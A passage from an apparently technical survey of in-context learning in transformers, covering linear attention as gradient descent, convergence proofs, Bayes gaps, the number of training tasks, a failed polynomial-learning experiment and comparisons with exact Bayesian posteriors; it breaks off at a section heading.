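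Rotating all the inputs or flipping the sign of all the outputs leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged. The researchers use these symmetries to show that every optimal layer predicts $\eta\sum_jy_j(x_j\cdot x)$, which is the prediction after one gradient step from zero. Their formula for $\eta$ simplifies to $1/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$, the best step size calculated earlier.

This result hardly depends on the tasks. If a random neural network generates the outputs, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem, possibly with a different step size. A one-layer model may therefore resemble gradient descent simply because its architecture can do little else.

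The distribution of the inputs matters more. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, derive the best layer for noiseless data whose inputs have any covariance matrix $H$, and *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* adds noise. With a standard Gaussian prior, the forecast is

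$$\hat y=x^\top\Gamma^*\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^ny_jx_j\Big),\qquad \Gamma^*=\Big(\frac{n+1}{n}H+\frac{\operatorname{tr}H+\sigma^2}{n}I\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is a preconditioned gradient step, in which a matrix replaces the single step size. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the prompt has 20 noiseless examples. The step sizes are then 0.90 in the first direction and 6.25 in the second, which on average recover 90% and 63% of the true vector's components. A single step size of 0.90 would recover only 9% of the component in the second direction.

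For long prompts, $\Gamma^*$ approaches $H^{-1}$, so the weights store the inverse of the average covariance over all prompts. Ridge regression instead inverts a matrix computed from the particular prompt.

### Gradient flow reaches the best layer

These formulas describe the minimum of the loss. It is less obvious whether training reaches that minimum, because the layer computes $\Gamma$ as a product of separate weights, and the loss is not convex in those weights.

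In one dimension, the product is $p=uv$, where $u$ comes from the queries and keys and $v$ from the values. For noiseless inputs of variance 1, the loss is $\tfrac12g\,u^2v^2-uv$ plus a constant, with $g=1+2/n$. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then follows

$$\frac{du}{dt}=v\,(1-g\,uv),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=u\,(1-g\,uv).$$

If both weights start at the same small positive value, their product $p$ obeys $dp/dt=2p(1-gp)$. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at the optimum, $1/g$, which is 0.83 with ten examples per prompt. If the weights start with equal sizes and opposite signs, they both shrink towards zero instead. Zero is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum, so training doesn't reach the optimum.

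Zhang and colleagues prove convergence in any dimension for starting weights that avoid this problem. All weights start at zero except for one number in the value matrix and one $d\times d$ block in the merged query–key matrix. The number is $s>0$, and the block is $s\,\Theta\Theta^\top$, where $\Theta\Theta^\top$ has Frobenius norm 1 and $\Theta H\neq0$. The scale $s$ must also satisfy

$$s^2\,\lVert G\rVert\sqrt d<2,\qquad G=\frac{n+1}{n}H+\frac{\operatorname{tr}H}{n}I,$$

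where $\lVert G\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$. Gradient flow then converges to a global minimum, at which the layer's matrix is $\Gamma^*=G^{-1}$.

The proof shows that along the whole training path, the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the difference between the current loss and its minimum. This condition, called a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, prevents training from stalling at a higher loss, even though the loss function isn't convex.

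The theorem assumes unlimited training prompts, noiseless outputs and these particular starting weights. $\Theta$ can be a random matrix, but the rest of the pattern is more orderly than the random starting weights of an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues leave other starting weights to future work.

### The error that remains after perfect training

The table uses the formulas above to compare a perfectly trained layer with the exact answer for noiseless regression in eight dimensions with standard Gaussian inputs. Predicting zero for every input gives an error of 1.

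| Examples in the test prompt | Layer trained on 16 examples | Layer trained at the test length | Exact Bayesian answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

With 16 examples, least squares recovers the task exactly, but the layer has an error of 0.36. More training would not reduce this error because, by the theorem, training has already found the best weights. Reducing it would require more layers after this one, or some other way to invert the matrix of the current prompt.

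The first column also shows the drawback of fixing the step size in the weights. A layer trained on prompts of 16 examples shrinks its estimate to 64% of the true vector, which reduces the error caused by variation in short prompts. It applies the same shrinkage to an unlimited prompt, where none is needed. On four examples its step is too long, and it does worse than predicting zero. Zhang and colleagues bound the error by the sum of two terms. The first falls as one over the length of the test prompt and the second as one over the square of the training length, so a longer test prompt can't remove the second.

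*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed* nevertheless calls the trained layer nearly Bayes optimal. This is true up to a constant factor when test prompts are about as long as the training prompts and the noise in the outputs is at least comparable to the signal. In eight dimensions with 16 examples and a noise variance of 8, equal to the signal's variance, the layer has an error of 0.52 and ridge regression about 0.42. With the noise variance of 0.25 used earlier, the layer's error is more than ten times that of ridge regression. One gradient step is a good substitute for ridge regression mainly when ridge regression can't learn much from the prompt either.

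### Changed inputs

A trained layer can handle some prompts that differ from its training data. If the outputs are a nonlinear function of the inputs, the layer's predictions approach those of the best linear fit as training and test prompts get longer. The new input can also come from a different distribution than the example inputs, as long as the example inputs have the same covariance as in training.

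Changing the covariance of the examples is much more damaging, because $\Gamma^*$ contains the training covariance. If every input in a long prompt is twice as large as in training, the layer's prediction is about four times the correct value. Least squares is unaffected, since it computes the covariance from the prompt.

Varying the covariance during training does not fix this, because the layer uses one matrix for all prompts and no setting of its weights does well on all of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow still reaches a global minimum for random diagonal covariance matrices, again from suitable starting weights. Even at this minimum, when the variances are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the prompts are very long, the layer's average forecast is one third of the correct value.

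GPT-2-style transformers do better. Zhang and colleagues trained these models on regression in 20 dimensions, with prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. Models trained only on standard Gaussian inputs also worked on inputs with random covariances of the same average size, but failed when the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on random covariances helped, although the models still did not match least squares at the largest scale.

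The error also rose sharply when test prompts were longer than the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the position vectors are the cause. The model learns one for each position, so any position beyond the training length still has its random starting vector. This would be a failure of training, since the training prompts never produced a gradient for those vectors.

### The number of training prompts

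With limited data, the weights that minimize the training loss may not minimize the expected loss. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed* analyses this for a layer that trains $\Gamma$ directly instead of as a product, which makes the problem convex. Stochastic gradient descent sees $T$ prompts once each, and every prompt has a new task. Apart from constants, the expected excess loss over the best layer is at most

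$$\text{remaining starting error}+(\operatorname{tr}H+\sigma^2)\,\frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{T/\log T}.$$

The first term comes from the remaining distance to the optimum and shrinks exponentially. In the second term, the effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ counts the entries of $\Gamma$ that noticeably affect the forecasts. For inputs with equal variance in all directions, $D_{\text{eff}}$ eventually equals $d^2$, so the number of prompts must be large compared with $d^2$. Lu and colleagues' theory requires the same order of data.

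If the variance of the inputs halves from each direction to the next, the bound no longer depends on $d$. In a simulation with 100-dimensional inputs of this kind and 200 examples per prompt, the layer's error approached that of ridge regression as the number of tasks rose from 10 to 100,000.

The paper presents this as consistent with the success of Raventós and colleagues on a limited number of tasks. But its theorem assumes that each task appears in only one prompt, so it doesn't address whether a model that sees the same tasks thousands of times will memorize them.

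*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, from November 2026, gives the full course of training when a layer makes repeated passes over the same $P$ prompts. Each prompt has its own task, so $P$ is both the number of prompts and the task diversity. The model merges the queries and keys into one matrix and fixes the values, which makes the forecast for prompt $\mu$ linear in the trained weights $\theta$. It can be written $s_\mu\cdot\theta$, where $s_\mu$ contains products of numbers from the prompt. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, gradient flow is a linear differential equation:

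$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=b-A\theta,\qquad A=\frac1P\sum_\mu s_\mu s_\mu^\top+\lambda I,\qquad b=\frac1P\sum_\mu y_\mu s_\mu .$$

Along each eigenvector of $A$, with eigenvalue $a_i$, the solution from a start at zero is

$$\theta_i(t)=\frac{b_i}{a_i}\big(1-e^{-a_it}\big).$$

Along a direction with eigenvalue $a_i$, training covers 99% of the distance to the final value in time $4.6/a_i$. That time is 4.6 for an eigenvalue of 1 and 460 for an eigenvalue of 0.01, so directions in which the prompts vary little take much longer to learn.

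The main comparison uses ten dimensions, 100 examples per prompt and $\lambda=0.01$. With these settings, the layer has 110 trainable weights that matter. Ten prompts contain information about at most ten directions in this space, and the weights stay at zero in the other 100. The layer fits its ten training prompts almost perfectly, but its loss on new tasks rises during training, whereas it falls with 100 prompts.

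Gradient flow converges to the unique minimum of the training loss in both cases, so when the layer fails, the optimizer does not cause the failure. With ten prompts, many different weights fit the data, and the training loss does not favour those that work on new tasks. Here the layer fits particular prompts, which is a simpler kind of memorization than that of the memorizing predictor, which infers the task from a prompt it has never seen.

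### Several layers and text-like data

Most of the proven results are weaker with two layers than with one. Ahn and colleagues first restrict the weights so that each layer can only take a gradient step with its own matrix $A_\ell$. For two layers, standard Gaussian data and symmetric matrices, they prove that the matrices are diagonal at some global minimum, so each coordinate has its own step size.

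For more layers, they study critical points, where the gradient is zero. One of these corresponds to gradient descent preconditioned by the inverse covariance of the inputs. With fewer restrictions on the weights, another corresponds to a generalized form of GD++, the variant that von Oswald and colleagues found in trained models. Mahankali and colleagues note that the proofs show the gradient can be arbitrarily small for weights of this form, not that it is exactly zero.

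A critical point can be a saddle, as in the one-dimensional example, so these results don't show that training ends there. The evidence that it does comes from experiments on three-layer linear transformers, in which Ahn and colleagues found the predicted structure in the trained weights. The loss at these points was close to zero, which suggests they may be global minima.

Even when training succeeds, it may not find the weights that a researcher constructed. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) studies sentences that end with a trigger word. The trigger also appears earlier in the sentence, followed by an output word, and the model must predict that same output word at the end. The paper constructs a one-layer transformer that does this by attending to words that follow the trigger.

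If training adjusts only one number per trigger word and the construction fixes everything else, the loss falls exponentially to the lowest possible value. When standard gradient descent instead adjusts the whole query–key matrix from zero, the matrix's direction provably converges, for some versions of the task, to one about 55 degrees away from the constructed solution.

This theorem is about the weights, not the loss, so the other solution may predict the training sentences just as well. But the theorem shows that a convergence proof for a convenient family of weights does not necessarily describe training when all the weights can change.

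### A failure to learn polynomials

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) reports the clearest negative result. Each sequence consists of pairs $x,f(x)$ in which no input repeats. Half the time, $f$ is a polynomial of a fixed degree modulo 17, so the output is the remainder after division by 17. Otherwise, $f$ is a random one-to-one function on the numbers from 0 to 16. To predict the next output, a Bayesian predictor has to infer from the examples which kind of function produced them.

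The degree-one polynomials are the 272 functions $ax+b$ with $a\neq0$. Any two examples with different outputs fit exactly one of them, so they provide no evidence about the kind of function. If a third example fits the same function, the odds in favour of a polynomial become 15 to 1, because a random function could have given any of the 15 unused outputs. A fourth matching example raises the odds to 210 to 1, and the forecast becomes almost certain.

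The researchers trained a six-layer transformer with 2.8 million weights for 150,000 steps, using three random seeds per degree. They also trained an eight-layer model with 25 million weights on degree one, with eight seeds. The table gives the average difference, in bits, between the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the model's forecast and that of the exact forecast.

| Function | Examples that determine it | Error, 2.8 million weights | Error, 25 million weights |
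|---|---|---|---|
| $x+c$ modulo 16 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| $cx$ modulo 17 | 1 | 0.03 | – |
| $ax+b$ modulo 17 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Degree 2 | 3 | 1.06 | – |
| Degree 3 | 4 | 1.05 | – |
| Degree 4 | 5 | 1.42 | – |
| Degree 5 | 6 | 1.27 | – |

A forecaster that only avoids repeating earlier outputs would have an error of 1.1 to 1.2 bits at degree one, depending on whether the average includes the last output, which the earlier ones determine by elimination. The trained models therefore seem to have learned only this rule. A model nine times as large did no better, although the same increase in size reduced the error on $x+c$ by a factor of 15.

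Dalal and colleagues attribute the failure to the depth of the required computation. To find $a$ directly from two examples, a network has to divide one difference by another modulo 17. But finding $c$ in $cx$ also requires division, and the model learned that task almost perfectly.

A network also doesn't need to divide, because it can store the list of 272 functions, as in the earlier design for a finite list of tasks. One layer copies each input next to its output, and a feed-forward network marks the 16 functions that pass through that pair. Attention averages the marks over all examples, and only a function that fits every example has an average of 1. Two more feed-forward networks pick out that function and look up its value at the new input. This design needs at most four layers and vectors of roughly 350 numbers. The larger model has eight layers and vectors of length 512, so the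 design should fit, and the model's failure at degree one is probably not due to an inability to represent a solution.

Results for higher-degree polynomials are harder to interpret. There are 4,624 polynomials of degree two and about 23 million of degree five, too many to store in this way. Many are also not one-to-one. A quadratic modulo 17 takes only nine different values, so an output must repeat by the tenth example, which rules out the random alternative.

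Training may fail on $ax+b$ because the network gains nothing until it combines two examples correctly. From one example, it can learn only that the next output will be different. For $x+c$, a single example is already enough to improve the forecast. In linear regression, each example reduces the error a little, so gradient descent can improve the network gradually.

The training setup may also be responsible. Without a special schedule, the model for $x+c$ went 80,000 steps without making progress on recognizing the structure, then learned it suddenly. It learned about five times faster when 95% of the early sequences came from structured functions and that share then fell gradually to 50%. Dalal and colleagues trained on polynomials for 150,000 steps, less than twice the length of that plateau, and didn't try this schedule or longer training. They leave open whether the task is unlearnable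 or just too hard for their methods.

Short training is a less likely explanation for the failure in another experiment from the same paper. The function is again $x+c$, but each sequence renames the 16 numbers at random and begins with a header that gives the new names. Models with up to 316 million weights failed, and training a model with 25 million weights for 500,000 steps did not help. A transformer trained only to read the header reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 training steps, and others had learned the addition with fixed names. A sufficiently deep network could do these two tasks one after the other, but a model trained to combine them reached only 18.6% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

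Researchers could test whether the same is true of $ax+b$ by starting training from the hand-built weights. If the loss stayed low, the solution would be stable and the difficulty would be finding it. They could also train on the 272 functions alone before adding the random ones. If this worked, it would show that the failure depends on the data mixture and not on gradient descent in general.

### Proved and observed gaps

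For one layer of linear attention, there are proofs of the gap to ridge regression and, under the conditions of Zhang and colleagues, of training's convergence to the best layer. The bound on the number of tasks and the exact solution for repeated prompts also apply only to one such layer, and both assume the matrix is trained directly instead of as a product. For deeper linear transformers, Ahn and colleagues prove where training could end but not that it ends there.

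For softmax transformers with several layers, the gaps discussed here have been observed but not proved. The failure on $ax+b$ is strong evidence that training can fail to find good weights that exist. A proof would have to show that gradient descent from ordinary starting weights reaches neither the constructed solution nor any other that predicts equally well.

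## How closely trained transformers match the exact posterior

Training leaves a large Bayes gap in the polynomial experiment, but in many other experiments the gap is close to zero. Most of the experiments below draw a new task for every training sequence, so the model has no short list of tasks to memorize. The priors are all known, and the models are small, with at most tens of millions of weights.

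### Mixtures of regression families

Panwar and colleagues provided early evidence with the noiseless regression mixture described earlier, in which the first component of $w$ is 3 or −3 with equal probability and the other nine are standard Gaussian. Each example changes the relative weights of the two families in the exact forecast.

Suppose the first component of the first example's input is 1, the squares of the other nine add up to 9, and the output is 3. If the first component of $w$ is 3, the output has mean 3 and variance 9. If it is −3, the output has mean −3 and the same variance. The example is therefore $e^{36/18}\approx7.4$ times as probable if the first component of $w$ is 3 than if it is −3, which gives 3 a posterior probability of 0.88. The posterior mean of this component is $0.88\times3-0.12\times3\approx2.3$.

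The transformer's error matched that of the exact forecast, but two predictors can have the same average error and make different forecasts. So the researchers also recovered the vector $w$ behind the transformer's forecasts. They kept the prompt fixed, collected the outputs for 20 new inputs and solved for the vector that produces them. This vector was almost identical to the exact posterior mean.

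They also built prompts in which the first component of every input is zero. These examples contain no information about the sign of the first component of $w$, so the exact estimate of that component stays at 0. The transformer's estimate also stayed near 0, whereas a model that first picked a family would have given 3 or −3. A new model trained with prior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 started near the exact value of 1, since $\tfrac23\times3-\tfrac13\times3=1$.

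The forecasts also followed the prior when the functions were sums of waves of different frequencies. A model showed no preference for low frequencies if every function in training could contain all ten frequencies. Another model was trained on a mixture of ten families of functions, with the lowest frequency appearing in every family and the highest in only one. This model favoured low frequencies after a few examples. The preference reversed when the researchers shifted the training data towards high frequencies.

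Some posteriors have no convenient formula. For regression with sign vectors or low-rank matrices, Panwar and colleagues approximated the posterior mean by sampling, and the transformer's errors were close to those of the approximation. For other families, they could compare the transformer only with strong standard methods, which is weaker evidence that it matches the posterior.

Even on functions from the training family, transformers did not always match the exact predictor. In one test, the function was a weighted sum of fixed random cosines of the input. The transformer did well with one or four input dimensions, but with ten, its error fell little after about 15 examples and stayed far above that of the exact predictor. In another test, with step-shaped functions, the standard 12-layer model had an error of 0.18 after 32 examples, while a 24-layer model reached 0.07, the same as the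 exact predictor.

### Functions outside the training family

How a transformer behaves on functions outside its training family depends on how varied the training was. In one experiment, Panwar and colleagues trained a model on weighted sums of the same 20 products of two input components, then tested it on sums with some or all of the products replaced. The exact predictor for the training data is least squares on the original 20 products, which cannot fit the new functions. The transformer's errors were close to those of this predictor even when all 20 products were new. However, the error of least squares rises sharply at 20 examples, and the transformer avoided this rise when only one product had changed, but not when many had.

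In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on 10 to 5,000 sets of ten products, out of about 29 billion possible sets. Models trained on few sets failed on new ones. Models trained on thousands did about equally well on new and familiar sets, but did worse on familiar sets than models trained on few. They departed from the Bayesian predictor for the training data in the same way as models in the task-diversity experiments. Drawing new weights for every sequence did not prevent this, because the list of sets was still finite.

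### Eliminating one-to-one mappings

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* tests transformers on discrete hypotheses. Each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping on the numbers from 1 to 20 and reveals it one pair at a time. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ such mappings, and training used fewer than ten million sequences, so the model cannot memorize all the mappings.

With only four numbers, we can do the elimination by hand. There are 24 mappings, all equally probable at first. If 2 maps to 4, six remain. If 3 also maps to 1, two remain. One sends 1 to 2 and 4 to 3, and the other sends 1 to 3 and 4 to 2.

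| Pairs seen | Mappings left | Forecast for a new input | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 1, 2, 3 or 4, each 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 2→4 | 6 | 1, 2 or 3, each 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 2→4, 3→1 | 2 | 2 or 3, each 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2→4, 3→1, 1→3 | 1 | 2 | 0.00 |

With 20 numbers, the forecast after $k$ pairs gives each of the $20-k$ unused outputs the same probability, so its entropy is $\log_2(20-k)$ bits. A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million weights matched this entropy to within 0.003 bits on average over 2,000 new mappings.

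A forecast can have the same entropy as the exact one and still give the wrong probabilities. After the pair 2→4, for example, a forecast that gives 1/3 each to 1, 2 and 4 also has an entropy of 1.58 bits, but it includes an impossible output and leaves out a possible one. The researchers therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact forecast. It was about 0.0012 bits for inputs the model had not yet seen in the sequence, so the model's forecasts were close to the exact ones.

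This is strong evidence about the network's output but only a modest test of inference, because the exact forecast requires only a record of which outputs have appeared. A network can keep that record without representing any mapping. The models that failed on polynomials had learned much the same rule, which was not enough for that task.

### Hypotheses listed in the prompt

In the mapping experiment, the prior is the same for every sequence, so the weights can store all of it. *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* (Lin, Bharti and Lee, 2025) instead puts the set of possible tasks in the prompt. Each task, or hypothesis, assigns 0 or 1 to each of a finite number of inputs. The prompt first lists a set of hypotheses, then gives examples that follow one hypothesis chosen at random from the list.

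Suppose there are three inputs and the prompt lists the hypotheses 001, 010 and 110, where each digit is the label of one input. If the first input has label 0, only 001 and 010 remain, and the second input is equally likely to have label 0 or 1. If the prompt instead lists 010, 011 and 100, the same example leaves 010 and 011, so the second label must be 1. A model therefore has to get the prior from the prompt before it can use the examples.

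Lin and colleagues trained transformers on some sets of hypotheses and tested them on others. Some test sets recombined hypotheses from training, and others contained only new ones. The models generalized to both kinds, and a few dozen training sets were enough for near-perfect results. Models that received the list of hypotheses were much more accurate than models that received only the examples.

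A memorizing predictor with one fixed list could not do this, because it would give every new hypothesis a probability of zero. However, the experiment scores only whether the most probable answer is right, so it does not measure how close the forecasts are to the exact posterior. A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.51 gets the same score as one that gives it 0.99.

### Following a hidden state

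In the experiments so far, the hidden task stays the same throughout the sequence. In a hidden Markov model, the hidden state changes from step to step, so the posterior has to change even without new evidence. Write $A_{rs}$ for the probability of moving from state $r$ to state $s$, $B_s(o)$ for the probability of symbol $o$ in state $s$, and $p_t(s)$ for the posterior probability of state $s$ after $t$ symbols. Each update first lets the state move and then applies Bayes's rule to the new symbol $o_t$:

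$$m_t(s)=\sum_r p_{t-1}(r)\,A_{rs},\qquad p_t(s)=\frac{m_t(s)\,B_s(o_t)}{\sum_r m_t(r)\,B_r(o_t)}.$$

Here $m_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ just before the new symbol appears.

Suppose a process starts in state A or B with equal probability and stays in the same state at each step with probability 0.9. State A produces red with probability 0.8 and blue with probability 0.2, and state B has these probabilities swapped. After red, the probability of A is 0.8. The state may then change, so the probability of A at the next step is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. If the next symbol is blue, the probability of A falls to 0.42. It would be 0.5 if the state were fixed, because red and blue would cancel, but when the state can change, the more recent symbol has more weight.

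*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* uses five states and five symbols, with new probabilities for every sequence. A header encodes these probabilities, so the model has to infer only the state. The best transformer's entropy error was 0.000075 bits within the training length of 20 steps, but rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50.

The error rises smoothly after step 20, without a sudden jump, and the researchers take this as evidence that the model learned a general update rather than a computation for exactly 20 steps. The smooth rise supports their reading, but the error at 50 steps is still almost 400 times as large as at 20. The model may have learned an approximate update whose errors accumulate.

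The smallest error is also not typical of transformers of this size. Another transformer with about the same number of weights, which the researchers used for a comparison with other networks, had an error of 0.049 bits within 20 steps, about 650 times as large.

### Other network architectures

That comparison included an LSTM, a plain feed-forward network and Mamba, a recurrent network whose update rule depends on the current token. A third task tested recall by showing the model a list of symbol pairs, then the first symbol of one pair, and having it predict the second.

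| Network | Entropy error, one-to-one mappings (bits) | Entropy error, hidden Markov models (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

Three different architectures rule out mappings almost perfectly, and Mamba tracks the hidden state better than the transformer. So near-exact Bayesian forecasts are not unique to models with attention, as we would expect from the optimality theorem. The transformer's clearest advantage is in recall.

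*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* attributes the failures to operations that an architecture cannot carry out, but its results don't establish this, and it acknowledges that better initialization or tuning might narrow the gaps. The feed-forward network received the whole prompt as one long input, and it could represent the elimination rule by using one hidden unit per output to record whether that output has appeared. Its failure on the mappings is therefore a failure of training. The LSTM's failure on hidden Markov models may also be a failure of training, because the LSTM of Xie and colleagues did better than their transformer on prompts from such models.

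### Full distributions for continuous parameters

The transformer matched the exact forecast less closely in the paper's regression experiment, which used three dimensions, six examples and a noise variance of 0.25. It forecast a probability for each of 41 intervals, and its divergence from the exact forecast was 0.034 nats (0.049 bits), compared with 0.22 nats for the feed-forward network. An otherwise exact Gaussian forecast would diverge as much if its mean were off by about a quarter of its standard deviation. The transformer's divergence was about 40 times that in the mapping experiment, though the regression model was smaller and trained for a third as many steps.

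All these models predict an output. Producing the posterior over the hidden parameters themselves is harder. According to *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Reuter and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers for generalized linear models, which extend regression to outputs such as counts or yes–no answers, and for latent factor models, which explain many measurements by a few hidden quantities. The results were comparable to those of exact methods that require a lot of computation.

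This shows that a transformer can learn to output a posterior when trained to do so, but not that a model trained only to predict the next output computes one as an intermediate step.

### Sources with shared structure

In October 2026, Feder and Urbanke published the most detailed comparison so far. Besides coins, they use Markov chains in which the transitions from one token contain information about the transitions from others. They compare the transformer with an "informed" Bayesian predictor, which is given the family of sources and the prior but must infer each sequence's parameters from its tokens, as the transformer does.

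| Source | The same in every sequence | New in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Known code | Each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, according to a fixed code, and each value follows its own Markov chain | The two transition matrices |
| Secret code | Each of 16 tokens stands for a pair, with 2 and 8 possible values | The code and the two matrices |
| Uniform base | No token is more common than another in general | The 64 rows of transition probabilities |
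| Shared base | All 64 rows are random variations on one list of token frequencies | The frequencies and the rows |
| Mixture | One of the three 64-token families, with equal probability | The family and its parameters |

The structure makes learning much faster because, when the code is known, a forecaster has to learn two 8-by-8 matrices instead of one 64-by-64 matrix. The next table gives the largest difference in loss between the transformer and the reference, in bits per token, across the settings and sequence positions tested. Where an entry has two numbers, they come from two training runs.

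| Source | Two layers | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Known code | 0.124 | 0.044, 0.049 (four layers) |
| Uniform base | 0.087 | 0.037, 0.041 (four layers) |
| Secret code | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.025, 0.022 (eight layers) |
| Shared base, up to 64 tokens | 0.217, 0.220 | 0.007, 0.005 (eight layers) |
| Mixture, up to 4 tokens | 0.020, 0.019 | 0.008, 0.007 (four layers) |

Two-layer models fall furthest short when they have to discover the structure within each sequence. With the secret code, the informed predictor's regret (its extra loss from not knowing the source) is 0.038 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, and the eight-layer models reach 0.040 bits. The two-layer models reach only 0.143 and 0.134 bits. This is worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian forecaster that treats the 16 tokens as unrelated, so the two-layer models gained little or nothing from the hidden pairs.

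More data hardly helped the two-layer models. In one run, four times as many training sequences reduced the gap at 1,024 tokens only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. Doubling the data for an eight-layer model reduced its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. Feder and Urbanke infer that two layers lack the capacity for this task. They suggest that a network has to first count which tokens follow which, then compare the counts to find tokens that share a value, and then make a forecast.

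Two four-layer models with the same settings ended with gaps of 0.069 and 0.019 bits, so capacity alone does not explain the gaps. Four layers can reach a gap of 0.019 bits or less, so training limited the other run. The eight-layer models were also wider, with about 26 million weights instead of half a million, so comparing them with the four-layer models does not isolate the effect of depth.

### Predictions for changed sources

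A small gap on ordinary test sequences confirms that training came near its optimum, but it provides little evidence about prompts that are rare or absent in training. Feder and Urbanke therefore froze the models and changed the source of the test sequences, without adjusting the transformer or the reference for the change. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement here, and the reference has no free parameters that could improve the fit, so a match is stronger evidence than a matching loss curve.

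In the first test, they randomly permuted the 64 labels of a known-code source. The code now groups the tokens wrongly, so the two values in a pair are no longer independent. A forecaster that continues to treat them as independent has a loss that never goes away. Suppose, for example, that a source produces the pairs (0,0) and (1,0) at random, with equal probability, which takes one bit per token to predict. If a permutation turns (1,0) into (1,1), both values look like fair coins. A forecaster that assumes independence then needs two bits per token, however long the sequence. In general, the permanent loss is

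$$\mathbb E\Big[\log_2\frac{P(a',b'\mid a,b)}{P(a'\mid a)\,P(b'\mid b)}\Big],$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the current values according to the original code, $a'$ and $b'$ are the next ones, and $P$ gives their long-run probabilities in the permuted source.

For sources with fairly predictable transitions, Feder and Urbanke calculated a permanent loss of 2.237 bits per token from the transition matrices of the test sources. After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer transformer's regret was 2.309 bits. The informed predictor's regret at that point was 2.299 bits, so most of the transformer's difference from 2.237 comes from the finite length. Always giving the 64 tokens equal probability would result in a regret of about 2.89 bits. On unpermuted sequences, the transformer's regret was only 0.066 bits. The transformer's loss on the test sources was therefore almost exactly what we would expect from Bayesian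 inference with the wrong assumption.

Agreement was worse earlier in the sequence. After 32 tokens, the two-layer model's regret was 0.21 bits higher than the reference's, and the four-layer model's was 0.06 bits higher.

In the second test, the source changed after 256 tokens, when one or both of the values in each pair got a new transition matrix. The informed predictor assumes a constant source, so it keeps counting the outdated transitions. It treats the two values separately, so two changes should add exactly twice as much loss as one. At 1,024 tokens, two changes added 0.350 bits to the transformer's regret, compared with 0.345 bits for twice the effect of one change.

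The number 0.345 comes from the transformer's own loss after one change, and any forecaster that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show the same doubling. The regrets are a better test of Bayesian behaviour. The transformer's regret was 0.239 bits after one change and 0.416 after two, compared with 0.236 and 0.417 for the reference.

The other two tests use particular kinds of prompt from the training family. One measures predictions made just after a token appears for the first time, when the sequence contains no example of what follows it. With a shared base, the rest of the sequence still shows which tokens are common. After 64 tokens, in one setting, this information lowers the reference's loss by 0.799 bits compared with a uniform forecast, and lowers an eight-layer transformer's loss by 0.793 bits. With a uniform base, token counts contain no such information,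 and a forecaster that relied on them would lose 0.337 bits. The transformer trained on that source lost less than 0.0005 bits. The first transformer used the token counts and the second ignored them, as their training priors require.

The last test measures how much token order improves prediction. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on ordinary sequences and another on shuffled ones, from which it could learn only frequencies. In a setting where order is informative, the first model's loss after 64 tokens was 0.263 bits lower than the second's, and the corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 0.262 bits. Where order contains no information, a predictor that uses it should do slightly worse than one that uses only frequencies. After 32 tokens, this difference was 0.031 bits for the Bayesian predictors and 0.067 and 0.061 bits for the transformers, about twice as large.

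### A coin outside the prior

The model trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 did not always match the exact predictor when the source changed. Feder and Urbanke tested it on a coin with a bias of 0.4. The exact predictor soon assigns nearly all its probability to a bias of 0.2, and after 256 tosses its regret is 0.151 bits per toss. The transformer did better, with a regret of 0.130 bits per toss. When the bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the two regrets differed by as much as 0.17 bits later in the sequence.

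The training data probably explain this. After 256 tosses, a coin with bias 0.4 has shown about 102 heads. The training coins show about 51 or 205, with a standard deviation of 6.4, so counts near 102 almost never occur in training at that length, and training does not determine the model's forecast for them. A second model was trained on biases from the whole interval, with every count of heads equally common in its training data. It stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayesian reference in all these tests, including those where the bias changed. The exact forecast depends only on the number of heads and tails, so it is the same for a sequence with a changing bias as for a training sequence with the same counts.

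## Whether matching predictions show a posterior inside the model

People who say that a transformer has a posterior over tasks may mean only that its predictions match those of Bayes's rule. They may instead mean that the posterior can be decoded from the model's intermediate vectors, or that the model uses the posterior, so that altering it inside the network changes the predictions as Bayes's rule prescribes. A lookup table with the right predictions would satisfy only the first claim, and a network could contain a decodable posterior that has no effect on its predictions.

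### Different posteriors with the same forecast

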